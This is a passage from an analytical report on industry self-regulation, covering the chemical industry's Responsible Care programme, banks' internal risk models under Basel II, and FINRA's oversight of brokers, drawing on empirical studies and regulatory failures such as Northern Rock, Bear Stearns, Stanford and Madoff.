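The economists also tried a simpler method, comparing members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar measured characteristics. The estimated reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or roughly 30%. Even this would save about $180 million a year, mostly by avoiding damage to equipment and buildings. But matching can't account for differences they couldn't measure. If managers who already cared about safety were more likely to join, matching would overstate the programme's effect.

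Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, though it's hard to say how many. This evidence doesn't show whether it made another Bhopal less likely. The 304 accidents in the sample were serious, but disasters that kill thousands are too rare for a study of this kind to measure the programme's effect on them.

### How accidents could fall while pollution rose

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents gave companies a better return than reducing toxic releases. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance costs and less risk of a lawsuit. Managers can often prevent accidents by paying closer attention, and workers are glad to cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Reducing toxic releases usually requires new equipment or a redesigned process, and many of the chemicals were legal to release, so a company could spend heavily for little return.

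The programme was also better suited to drawing executives' attention to safety than to forcing companies to invest. Chief executives had to sign their companies' yearly reports, and at quarterly regional meetings the leading companies' executives pressed the others to follow the codes. Expecting questions about safety may lead a chief executive to question his plant managers more, but it is less likely to persuade him to approve an expensive new production line.

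On this account, Responsible Care worked where following it was already in companies' interests. That would mean it did little about free-riding, but it could still have been useful, because managers often overlook improvements that would pay for themselves.

Another possibility is that members reported more pollution because they measured it better, not because they polluted more. Companies calculate their own figures for the Toxics Release Inventory, and a pollution code that makes them look harder for leaks could raise the releases they report. Deaths are much harder to overlook, so if this happened, the accident results would be more trustworthy than the pollution results. King and Lenox raised the possibility that members reported more carefully, but a constant bias would not have affected their comparison of each company with itself.

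The results could also differ because the studies used different instruments. Each study mainly measures the effect on companies whose decision to join was influenced by its instrument, and companies with one plant under local pressure may behave differently from companies that release a lot of hazardous air pollutants.

### Outside certification

By 2000 some industry leaders were publicly admitting that the programme's results were disappointing. In 2002 the association replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that outsiders had to verify. Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council pointed to these changes when The Duke Chronicle, the newspaper at Lenox's university, asked about the critical research (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to get an outside auditor to certify its management system.

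King later wrote for the Tuck School of Business that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had directly helped to improve the programme. If so, the public inventory of toxic releases contributed too, because they couldn't have compared members with non-members without it. The trade magazine Chemical Processing was impressed by how far the programme had come, given that it may have begun as a way to avoid regulation, and singled out its compulsory auditing.

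In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic followed 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change at other companies, and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on average.

This result gives little support to the view that outside checks would have fixed the early programme, but it doesn't prove that certification was useless. Serious accidents are so rare that a moderate effect would be hard to detect. At the rate in the earlier study, 500 plants would have about eight accidents a year, so a 20% reduction would prevent one or two, and chance could hide that. Some members had also used the voluntary verification since 1994, which would leave less for the compulsory version to change.

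The certifiers may also have been checking the wrong thing. Certifying a management system means confirming that a company has procedures and follows them, and a company can do both and still have a corroded pipe. Companies also usually hire their own certifiers for this work, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

### What the law did in the same years

Congress responded to Bhopal before the American chemical industry had adopted its code. In August 1985, a leak at another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. The following year Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory. A factory with at least ten employees has to report its releases of a listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of that chemical in a year, or uses more than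 10,000, but the Act doesn't limit how much it may release.

Public reporting lets outsiders tell companies apart, whereas a code gives every member the same badge, which King and Lenox say can act as a "smoke screen" for the worst of them. A journalist or a neighbour can look up two plants in the inventory and see which is dirtier. A careful company can then get credit for its own record and has less reason to fear its competitors' mistakes. Lenox suggests that governments can use such disclosure to reduce the need for collective self-regulation.

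It is hard to tell how much the inventory contributed to the large fall in releases after 1987, because every plant above the thresholds had to report, leaving no group of similar plants outside the scheme to compare them with. Lenox told the Duke newspaper that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The inventory may have contributed to the public pressure, but new air-pollution laws also took effect in these years, and some of the reported reductions may not have been real.

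The inventory is also a poor measure of the danger of a sudden disaster, since a plant can release almost nothing for years and then explode. Congress addressed this danger in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. Under them, OSHA issued a process-safety standard in 1992 to protect workers, and the EPA issued its Risk Management Program rule in 1996 to protect people living nearby. A plant that holds more than a set amount of certain dangerous substances must estimate the effects of its worst possible accident, run a prevention programme, and file a plan with the EPA.

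These rules cover many of the same topics as the process-safety code, and companies still design most of the details. But they also apply to companies outside the trade association, and the government can inspect plants and fine companies that don't comply. The rules also make the accident study harder to interpret, because it covered the years when both took effect. If members' plants were more likely to hold dangerous quantities of chemicals, the rules would have affected them more, and the economists could have mistaken some of the rules' effect for Responsible Care's.

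The EPA has since changed its position several times on who should audit these plants. The original rule let companies use their own staff. In January 2017 the EPA required outside audits after certain accidents, but it dropped the requirement in 2019, before it had taken effect. A new rule in March 2024 restored it for plants that have had a serious accident and also required those plants to investigate the root cause. The rule would also require many refineries and chemical plants to consider safer technologies, and would give workers more power to stop dangerous operations.

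In March 2025 the EPA announced it would reconsider the 2024 rule. As issued, the rule gave plants until May 2027 to meet most of its new requirements, so accident records up to 2026 can't show whether outside audits work better when the law requires them than when a trade association does.

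## Banks' own risk models before the 2008 crisis

Under the Basel II accord, which took effect in Europe from 2007, a bank that estimated its own risk too low could legally operate with less of its shareholders' money at stake, whereas a chemical company that graded itself generously under Responsible Care looked better to its trade association.

### Why banks must hold capital

A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that comes from shareholders rather than depositors or other lenders. If a bank has lent out $100 million, $92 million of it from depositors and $8 million from shareholders, it can lose up to $8 million and still repay its depositors. Larger losses fall on the depositors, or on taxpayers if the government has guaranteed the deposits. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, and the less they invest, the higher their return in a good year. Banks therefore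 tend to want less capital than is good for everyone else.

The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the major economies, agrees on minimum standards that governments then write into law. Its first accord, in 1988, required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their "risk-weighted" assets. A company loan had a weight of 100%, so a $100 million loan required $8 million of capital. A residential mortgage had a weight of 50%, so the same amount of mortgage lending required $4 million. These weights were crude, because a loan to the safest company required as much capital as a loan to one close to bankruptcy. A bank could therefore lend to riskier companies, and earn more interest, without holding more capital.

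Basel II, which the Basel Committee published in June 2004, was meant to fix this. Banks could use a more detailed set of standard weights or apply for permission to use the internal ratings-based approach, under which they estimated the risk of each loan themselves. The Committee planned to keep the total amount of capital in the banking system about the same, while giving banks "incentives to adopt the more advanced risk-sensitive approaches". In practice, the main incentive was a lower capital requirement.

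### The formula

Banks didn't design the whole calculation. They supplied estimates, which they put into a formula that the Committee had written. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets it out. For a loan to a company, the capital requirement as a share of the loan is:

capital = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × maturity adjustment

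| Symbol | Meaning | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Probability that the borrower defaults within a year | The bank |
| LGD | Loss given default, the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults during a downturn | The bank, if it has permission to use the "advanced" version |
| R | How closely the borrower's fortunes follow the wider economy | The Committee, from 24% for the safest companies to 12% for the riskiest |
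| N | The standard normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability | Mathematics |
| G | The inverse of N, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations | Mathematics |
| 0.999 | The confidence level, at which losses exceed capital in one year in 1,000 | The Committee |
| Maturity adjustment | Extra capital for longer loans, because the borrower has more time to get into trouble | The Committee, using the length of the loan and the bank's PD |

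The formula treats a company as defaulting when its assets are worth less than it owes. G(PD) measures how far the assets would have to fall before it defaults. The term with G(0.999) adds the effect of a very bad year for the whole economy, and N converts the result back into a default rate for that year. Banks are supposed to cover their average losses from provisions and income, so the formula subtracts PD and requires capital only for losses beyond the average.

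The maturity adjustment is (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where M is the loan's maturity in years and b is (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)². The table applies the formula to a 2.5-year loan on which the bank would lose 45% if the borrower defaulted.

| Step | Bank estimates a PD of 1% | Bank estimates a PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
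| Capital before the maturity adjustment | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Maturity adjustment | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital requirement | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Risk weight (the requirement × 12.5) | 92% | 70% |

On a $100 million loan, estimating the probability of default at 0.5% instead of 1% cuts the bank's required capital by $1.8 million, or about a quarter, even though the loan is the same. A supervisor would struggle to prove the lower estimate wrong. With 200 such borrowers, a bank should expect two defaults a year if the true probability is 1% and one if it is 0.5%, and a single year's results could easily fit either. A bank that is also allowed to estimate loss given default can save even more, because required capital falls in direct proportion to it.

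Underestimating risk also makes a bank more fragile than its supervisor thinks. If a bank reports a probability of default of 0.5% on a large and varied portfolio of one-year loans, but the true figure is 1%, the formula implies that its capital and provisions would be too small to cover its losses in about four years in 1,000 instead of one.

The Committee chose the high confidence level partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates. This margin works reasonably well against honest errors, since some estimates will be too high and others too low. It's much less useful if most of the errors reduce the capital banks have to hold.

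### Northern Rock

On 29 June 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised British banks, allowed Northern Rock to use its own risk models. Less than three months later, the Newcastle mortgage bank suffered the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. Getting the approval had taken two and a half years. Northern Rock had to go through several stress tests and show that it used its experience of arrears and repossessions to improve its decisions about new loans.

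The bank's models cut the average risk weight of its residential mortgages from 50% to about 15%. Basel II's new standard weight for an ordinary mortgage was 35%, so most of the reduction came from using the bank's own estimates. The Basel II formula easily produces a weight this low. For mortgages, the Basel Committee fixed the asset correlation at 15% and left out the maturity adjustment, so a 0.5% probability of default and a 20% loss after default give a risk weight of about 16%. These inputs are illustrative, but if the loss after default were really 40%, the weight would double.

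An anonymous blog post, *Northern Rock* (2007), quotes figures from Northern Rock's interim report showing that the bank's risk-weighted assets fell from about £33.9 billion to £18.9 billion. At 8%, its minimum capital would drop from £2.7 billion to £1.5 billion. The bank couldn't use all of this reduction immediately, because the Basel Committee had set temporary floors that started at 95% of the old requirement and fell to 80%. But it expected to have surplus capital for the next three to four years, and planned to return up to £400 million to shareholders. On 25 July it raised its interim dividend by 30%. *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%*, in The Irish Times, reports that its chief executive, Adam Applegarth, said the bank was still lending aggressively.

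Northern Rock's mortgages lasted for decades, but much of the funding for them had to be replaced within months. Retail customers provided only 22% of its funding at the end of 2006, down from 63% in 1997. It got most of the rest by selling securities backed by its mortgages and by borrowing from financial institutions. On 9 August 2007, these markets stopped functioning as investors worried about American mortgages, and Northern Rock had no buyers for about £5 billion of securities it was due to issue in September.

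On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, as the *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* recounts. Long queues formed outside the bank's branches the next day. The run ended after the government guaranteed the deposits on 17 September. Northern Rock cancelled its dividend later that month, and the government nationalised it in February 2008.

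Northern Rock ran out of money because it couldn't borrow, a risk the capital formula doesn't measure, so the approval of its models didn't cause the run. The FSA couldn't have learned from even an honest estimate of homeowner defaults what would happen if every funding market closed at once. The bank's board had approved 20 stress scenarios, 15 of which involved liquidity, but none covered a simultaneous closure.

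The FSA failed partly because it paid too little attention to Northern Rock. In July, after approving the bank's models, it told the bank that it wasn't comfortable with the bank's stress scenarios. The FSA's chief executive later said that it had asked for more tests of liquidity, while Applegarth thought it mainly wanted more tests of credit losses, such as those from a 40% fall in house prices. The Independent reported that the FSA's internal audit found that supervisors hadn't followed up rigorously with management on the weaknesses of the bank's business model. Three heads of department had been responsible for Northern Rock during the period under review, and none of them had met its senior management, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. Their division had been busy with takeovers of other banks and with work on Basel II.

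Parliament's Treasury Committee mainly blamed the directors for a "reckless business model", but also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty. An approved risk model may have made this failure more likely by giving supervisors a precise estimate of one risk and little reason to look for others.

Some evidence also suggests that Northern Rock's credit risk was higher than it had admitted. The bank had repeatedly said that its arrears were less than half the industry average. In April 2010 the FSA fined and banned two of its former executives for misreporting arrears, after finding that the bank had left out 1,917 loans. These penalties don't show that anyone fed false figures into the capital models, but the accuracy of any such model depends on the bank's records of who has stopped paying.

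According to the National Audit Office's *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012), Northern Rock lost £1.4 billion up to December 2008 and another £0.3 billion in 2009, more in total than the £1.5 billion minimum capital that its models implied. Not all of the losses came from bad mortgages, and Britain had a severe recession during this period, but capital is meant to absorb losses in such recessions. By 2009 the bank needed between £4.5 billion and £6 billion of new capital to continue in its existing form.

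### The SEC's programme for five investment banks

In the United States, the large investment banks were lightly supervised by comparison. The SEC regulated their subsidiaries that dealt in securities, but no government agency had legal authority to supervise the parent companies, as Compliance Week explained. This became a problem for the banks when the European Union required foreign financial groups to have a supervisor for the whole group. If the banks volunteered for SEC supervision, their European operations could avoid EU oversight, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC’s Requests For Additional Authority*.

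In 2004 the SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme for large investment banks, and Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined. The programme allowed the SEC to examine the banks' parent companies and required those companies to report their capital under a version of the Basel standards. In return, the banks could use their own risk models to calculate the capital of their main securities subsidiaries.

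Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. It had invested heavily in mortgage securities and relied on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew. Its liquid assets fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion in four days, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve.

In *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, found that Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements up to its collapse, which raised serious doubts about whether the requirements were adequate. SEC staff had known about the firm's concentration in mortgage securities, its high leverage (its assets relative to its shareholders' money) and its weaknesses in managing mortgage risk, but hadn't made the firm reduce them.

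Kotz also found that the SEC had approved four of the five banks' applications to use their own models before it had finished its inspections. The SEC had also let the banks' internal auditors review their risk management systems, although its rule called for outside auditors. Both decisions weakened the checks that were meant to make the banks' figures safe to rely on.

The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, announced the end of the programme the day after the audit's date. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work" and argued that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme. By the time of his announcement, it had no banks left to supervise. The law firm Shepherd Smith Edwards & Kantas noted that Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had been sold, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, and Goldman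 Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

Cox's explanation is partly right. A press report on an unredacted version of the audit, reposted as *shrinking capital ratios and growing* (2008), says that SEC staff asked Bear Stearns whether it was considering raising capital but didn't press it to do so, and had no power to force it. But Cox's explanation is also convenient for the SEC because it blames Congress. A bank that left the programme would have had to deal with European supervisors, so the SEC had more influence than the word "voluntary" implies. The SEC could also have finished its inspections before it approved the models, even though banks were free to leave.

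### Evidence that banks shaded their estimates

To learn whether banks in general skewed their risk models to lower their capital requirements, researchers had to compare many banks' estimates with other evidence. Northern Rock and Bear Stearns are only two cases and cannot show a general pattern.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) used data on individual loans to compare the two approaches in Germany. German banks that adopted the model-based approach moved their loan portfolios onto it in stages, so for a time the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard weights. The study found that, for loans under the models, the banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) were 0.5 to 1 percentage points lower than the default rates that followed. Half a point is the difference between the two columns in the worked example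 above.

Germany went into a deep recession in 2009, which could explain some of this gap, because a PD (probability of default) is supposed to be an average across good and bad years. But the recession hit both groups of loans, and those made under the models defaulted more often than those made under the standard weights, even though the banks assigned them lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the models. This is the most damaging result, because it suggests that loan officers knew about risk that didn't appear in the figures the banks gave their supervisor.

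Plosser and Santos avoided the problem of bad luck by comparing banks with one another. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2018), they used American syndicated loans, in which several banks each fund part of one loan to a company. Each bank separately estimates the probability that the company will default. The company's true risk is the same for all of them, so any consistent difference between their estimates must come from the banks.

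Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of borrowers' probability of default. Across a bank's portfolio, the difference could be as large as 1 percentage point, enough to raise its main capital ratio by up to a third. Mere disagreement about the borrowers shouldn't have depended on how badly each bank needed capital. The pattern also held for changes within the same bank, so it can't just be that some banks are permanently both optimistic and thinly capitalised. The effect was larger for big, risky and opaque loans, where understating the risk saves more capital or is harder to detect.

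Supervisors had a better way to catch banks that understated their trading risk. From the late 1990s, an amendment to the first accord let a bank calculate the capital for its trading with its own "value at risk" model, which estimated the loss the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors counted the days when losses exceeded that figure, called exceptions. An accurate model should produce two or three in 250 trading days. If there were four or fewer, the capital requirement was three times the bank's figure. The multiplier rose with the fifth exception and reached four at the tenth, so a bank with a very poor record had to hold a third more capital for the same reported risk.

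Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng used these exceptions to test whether banks understated their risk in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), since the losses of a bank that does so will exceed its own figure too often. They found that when a bank's equity fell, it had substantially more exceptions in the following quarter. The effect was strongest for banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress. The economists also checked whether the motive was saving capital. The penalty jumps at a certain number of exceptions, and banks' behaviour changed around that threshold as this motive would predict.

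A bank that has lost money may also face unusually volatile markets, which would produce exceptions even if the bank reported its risk honestly. The result for any single crisis is therefore hard to interpret, which is why the test based on the penalty matters. The study also shows the limits of a delayed penalty. A weak bank saves capital on the day it reports a low figure, but the supervisor can raise the multiplier only after exceptions have accumulated.

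The three studies use different data and have different weaknesses, but all find that banks' risk estimates were wrong in the direction that reduced the capital they had to hold. In two of the studies, the bias was worse at banks that were short of capital. None can show that a manager ordered anyone to lie, since a bank could get the same result by picking the most lenient of several defensible models.

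### What the models did and didn't cause

Few banks were using Basel II when the 2008 crisis began, so it would be wrong to blame it for most of the crisis. Royal Bank of Scotland, one of the crisis's largest casualties, said in its results for the first half of 2007 that it would start using the advanced approach the following year, according to American Banker's *Royal Bank Scotland 1st Half Table Of Financial Results*. American commercial banks weren't yet under Basel II. They still calculated their capital for loans using the first accord's risk weights, which were too crude to distinguish a safe mortgage from a very risky one.

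This defence doesn't cover the trading models, which banks had already used for about a decade. It also doesn't mean that Basel II would have helped if it had started earlier. British MPs on the Treasury Committee concluded in a later report, *Banking Crisis*, that the Basel rules hadn't worked and had arguably made things worse "by distracting the attention of leading experts". Northern Rock lends some support to this view, although one bank isn't enough to establish it.

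Many critics are probably wrong to say simply that the SEC's 2004 rule released the five investment banks from a limit on their debts, after which the banks borrowed more than 30 times their shareholders' money. The SEC's older rule set a limit of 15 to 1, but it applied to the securities subsidiaries, not the parent companies. Erik Sirri, who had run the SEC division responsible for the programme, pointed out in 2009 that the large subsidiaries had long used a different test, based on what their customers owed them. The Government Accountability Office reported the same year that three of the four banks it had examined earlier were more leveraged in 1998 than at the end of 2006.

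Leverage at the investment banks rose between 2004 and 2007. The SEC's rule may have contributed by lowering the capital that their subsidiaries needed, but nobody has shown how much of the increase it caused. The best argument in the rule's defense is that the parent companies had never had a leverage limit. If that is true, the SEC could still have asked for one when it became their supervisor, and it didn't.

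### Repairs after the crisis

Most of the reforms since 2008, including the Basel III accord, keep banks' models but give supervisors other figures to check them against.

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a specified recession. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American bank holding companies and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. It now runs regular tests with its own models, so a bank can't pass by submitting an optimistic estimate of its losses. In the European Union, banks calculate their own losses under a common scenario and supervisors challenge the results, which gives banks more room to understate losses. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models in much more detail. This would let outsiders find mistakes in them, but it would also help banks choose assets whose losses the models underestimate.

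Basel III's leverage ratio, which ignores risk estimates, requires a bank's highest-quality capital to be at least 3% of its total exposures. Northern Rock had assets of £101 billion at the end of 2006, so it would have needed about £3 billion, twice the minimum implied by its models. The comparison is rough because investors in its securities had taken on some of the risk of its mortgages. But a leverage ratio requires the same capital for a government bond as for a loan to a failing company, which encourages banks to hold the riskier one. Supervisors therefore use it alongside the risk-weighted requirement, so that each limits the damage from the other's errors.

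Basel III also has rules on liquidity risk, which brought down both Northern Rock and Bear Stearns. A bank must hold enough easily sold assets to get through 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

The "output floor", which the Committee agreed in 2017, limits how much a bank can save by using its own models, but it doesn't remove the reward for biased estimates. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If all its loans were company loans with a standard weight of 100%, it would gain nothing from estimating a probability of default much below 0.5%, where the formula already gives a weight of 70%. But it could still cut its capital requirement by a fifth if it understated a 1% probability as just above 0.5%.

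Supervisors have also inspected the models more closely. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank investigated 200 models at 65 banks, and its findings raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the assets those models covered. Some of the increase was a precaution where data were poor, so the total doesn't measure deliberate bias. National supervisors had approved these models, but a second review by people with more resources and some distance from the banks produced considerably higher figures.

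The Basel Committee's current framework still bases the capital requirement for most company loans on a bank's own estimates. The EU began applying the final part of Basel III in January 2025 and is phasing in the output floor, which is 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. Some easier terms for mortgages and for companies without a credit rating last beyond 2030. At 55%, the floor wouldn't affect a bank whose loans all resembled either loan in the worked example.

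In the United States, a 2010 law prevents large banks from using their own models to reduce their capital requirement below the one that applies to banks generally, which works like an output floor of 100%. In July 2023 US regulators proposed also ending the use of banks' own models for credit risk. Banks campaigned hard against the proposal, mainly because it would have raised their total capital. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced that the regulators would rewrite it to require roughly half the increase, and they never adopted the original version. They have since loosened the stricter leverage ratio for the largest US banks, under a rule that took effect in April 2026.

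## Industry regulators with legal force in securities and electricity

Unlike the five investment banks in the SEC's programme, American stockbrokers can't leave FINRA, their industry's regulator, and stay in business. A firm that FINRA expels has to stop trading securities for the public. Power companies have been in a similar position since 2007, when the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) became legally binding. FINRA and NERC are both supervised self-regulatory organisations (SROs).

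### How FINRA works

Dealers outside the stock exchanges organised the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 1939, a year after the Maloney Act allowed it. In 1971 the NASD opened the Nasdaq stock market, which it owned and regulated. In 2007 the NASD and the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated the exchange's members merged to form FINRA.

FINRA (2026) reports that it had 3,184 member firms and 639,723 registered individual representatives in 2025. Representatives must pass its exams, and firms pay fees based on their trading and income. In 2025 FINRA earned $222.2 million on its investments and gave its members $150 million in rebates. FINRA says that its budget assumes no income from fines and that its board or finance committee must approve how it spends them. Without these safeguards, it would have a reason to fine more firms whenever it ran short of money.

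Several proposals this year call for a body like FINRA to regulate AI developers. One of them, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. Thomas notes that the SEC rarely edits them.

FINRA examiners visit a firm every one, two or four years, depending on how risky they think it is. They also conduct special examinations after complaints and tips. In 2009 they were conducting more than 2,100 routine examinations and about 5,000 special ones a year, according to the *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009).

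Unlike the chemical industry's association, FINRA regularly expels members. Between 2004 and 2008, FINRA and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 firms a year, banned 433 representatives and collected $97.4 million in fines. Fines totaled about $76 million in 2025, including $26 million from Robinhood Securities, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). A lawyer who tracks FINRA's cases attributed their decline partly to a rising stock market and partly to FINRA resolving problems with firms instead of punishing them. The totals alone can't show whether brokers are behaving better or FINRA has become more lenient.

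### The missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s, most prices on American stock markets moved in eighths of a dollar. Dealers called market makers ran the trading on Nasdaq, each quoting one price to buy a stock and a higher one to sell it. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, called the inside spread, is a cost to investors. If those prices are $20 and $20.25, someone who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $250, compared with $125 if the gap is an eighth of a dollar.

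Christie and Schultz studied 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994). For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Quoting only even eighths keeps the inside spread at a quarter of a dollar or more. Christie and Schultz couldn't explain the pattern by trading volume or other normal influences on spreads, and they raised the possibility that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

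Newspapers reported the study on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began using odd eighths on 27 May, and that average spreads fell by nearly half. An NASD executive had also urged dealers at a meeting on 24 May to narrow their spreads, so the news coverage may not have been the only cause. The cost of dealing in these shares can't have halved overnight, so the dealers could evidently afford to charge less.

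*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argued that the economic characteristics of the stocks and "preference trading" explained the pattern, rather than collusion. In preference trading, a broker sends its orders to a favoured dealer who matches the best price on the market. A dealer who will get the order anyway has little reason to quote a better price.

This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for what the SEC described in its 1996 report on the NASD. Traders testified that dealers who quoted odd eighths got harassing phone calls, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them. Dealers who avoided odd eighths in their public quotes used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, a trading system whose prices the public couldn't see. Like the Justice Department, the SEC found no sign of an express agreement among all the dealers. They had learned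 to avoid odd eighths as a professional norm, and some of them enforced it.

The NASD had known about the convention for years. At a June 1990 meeting of its Trading Committee, one member described it as an "ethic" among dealers. The committee, which consisted largely of market makers, left the matter to a trade association. Two years later a senior executive wrote a memo about the missing odd eighths and recommended that the NASD protect dealers from harassment. The NASD didn't investigate, and when Christie and Schultz published their study, it publicly denied the problem and sponsored research to discredit them.

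Market makers also had much control over who got punished. NASD staff could not bring a disciplinary case without permission from committees on which these firms were heavily represented. This affected how NASD enforced the rule that dealers must honour the prices they quote. From 1991 to 1994 it brought six formal cases under this rule against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the largest dealers. In 1995, while the SEC was investigating, it brought 13. Meanwhile, it had been devoting substantial resources to pursuing firms that made heavy use of an automatic system for small orders, which the market makers disliked. In New York, a committee made up largely of people from market-making firms also delayed membership applications from firms likely to trade this way.

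This was capture by one group of members, and legal force made it more harmful. A firm can ignore a trade association that opposes its business model, but it couldn't deal in these securities without going through the NASD.

In the 1996 settlement, the NASD neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. It promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years on supervision and enforcement, and to have professional hearing officers preside over disciplinary cases. It had already put its regulatory work in a separate subsidiary and given people from outside the industry a majority on its main board.

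The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. It opened its formal inquiry only in the autumn of 1994, after the study, class action lawsuits and press reports. Outsiders could find the problem because they could get the data, as with the chemical industry's toxic releases.

### Stanford and Madoff

In 2009 FINRA's board asked four of its public governors, led by Charles Bowsher, to examine how FINRA had missed two enormous frauds.

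Allen Stanford's Houston brokerage sold certificates of deposit (CDs) issued by his bank in Antigua, which promised safe investments and unusually high returns. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources told the NASD that the CDs might be fraudulent. One, an anonymous letter writer claiming to be an insider, called the business a "massive Ponzi scheme", meaning that it paid old investors with new investors' money. An analyst concluded that CDs weren't securities and the NASD therefore had no jurisdiction.

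In July 2005 the SEC's Fort Worth office sent the NASD's Dallas office a five-page letter explaining why the returns on Stanford's CDs were "too good to be true". The Dallas office curtailed its investigation because of the same legal doubt, and the case ended with a $10,000 fine for misleading advertising. The Dallas staff didn't send the letter to senior management in Washington until December 2008. Stanford's customers held about $1.5 billion of the CDs in October 2004 and about $7.2 billion by the time the SEC shut the scheme down in February 2009.

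FINRA had more power than its Dallas staff realised. Bowsher and colleagues point out that FINRA could have questioned Stanford himself, because he was a director of a member firm. In January 2009 FINRA's office in Boca Raton, Florida, led unannounced visits to six of the firm's branches and learned that only Stanford and one colleague knew how the bank had invested most of its money.

The official who ran the Dallas office until 2003 became head of compliance at Stanford's firm in 2006. The committee found nothing to suggest that this had compromised later examinations.

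Bernard Madoff ran a respected brokerage and, on a separate floor, an investment business that was entirely fraudulent. The committee put investors' losses at $64 billion, including profits Madoff had invented. FINRA and the NASD had examined the brokerage at least every other year for two decades, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. But FINRA had no authority to enforce the law on investment advisers. Its examiners relied almost entirely on what firms told them, and Madoff's firm told them it had no customer accounts.

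The examiners did see one good clue. Madoff's firm made large regular payments to Cohmad, a small brokerage he partly owned, for bringing in investors, but Cohmad told FINRA they were mostly fees for executing trades. Such fees should change with the number of trades, yet in eight months of 2005 the monthly payment was exactly $581,150.17.

Madoff had chaired Nasdaq, his brother had been vice chairman of the NASD's board, and his son and niece had served on other NASD or FINRA bodies. The committee found no evidence of favouritism, but it interviewed only current FINRA employees, who had little reason to admit any.

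The SEC did no better than FINRA. It received complaints about Madoff that it never passed on to FINRA, examined his firm, and closed its investigation without formal action. A review published by the SEC (2009) found that its examiners hadn't checked his trading against an independent source, which would probably have exposed the fraud. The SEC had also understood the problem with Stanford's CDs by 2005 but took more than three years to stop him. These cases are therefore poor evidence that a government agency would have examined the firms better than FINRA did. They show more clearly that dividing responsibility between the two let each miss what the other knew.

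The committee wanted Congress to let FINRA regulate investment advisers. A bill introduced in 2012 would have allowed this, but Congress didn't pass it.

### Advisers with a record

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers every financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015, so it is better evidence of how ordinary advisers behave than famous frauds are. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was more than 15%. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders.

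Roughly half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs. Egan and colleagues reported in a 2016 draft that 44% of these found new jobs in financial services, so about 22 of every 100 offenders moved to another firm in the industry. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so a firm that hired one was taking a foreseeable risk.

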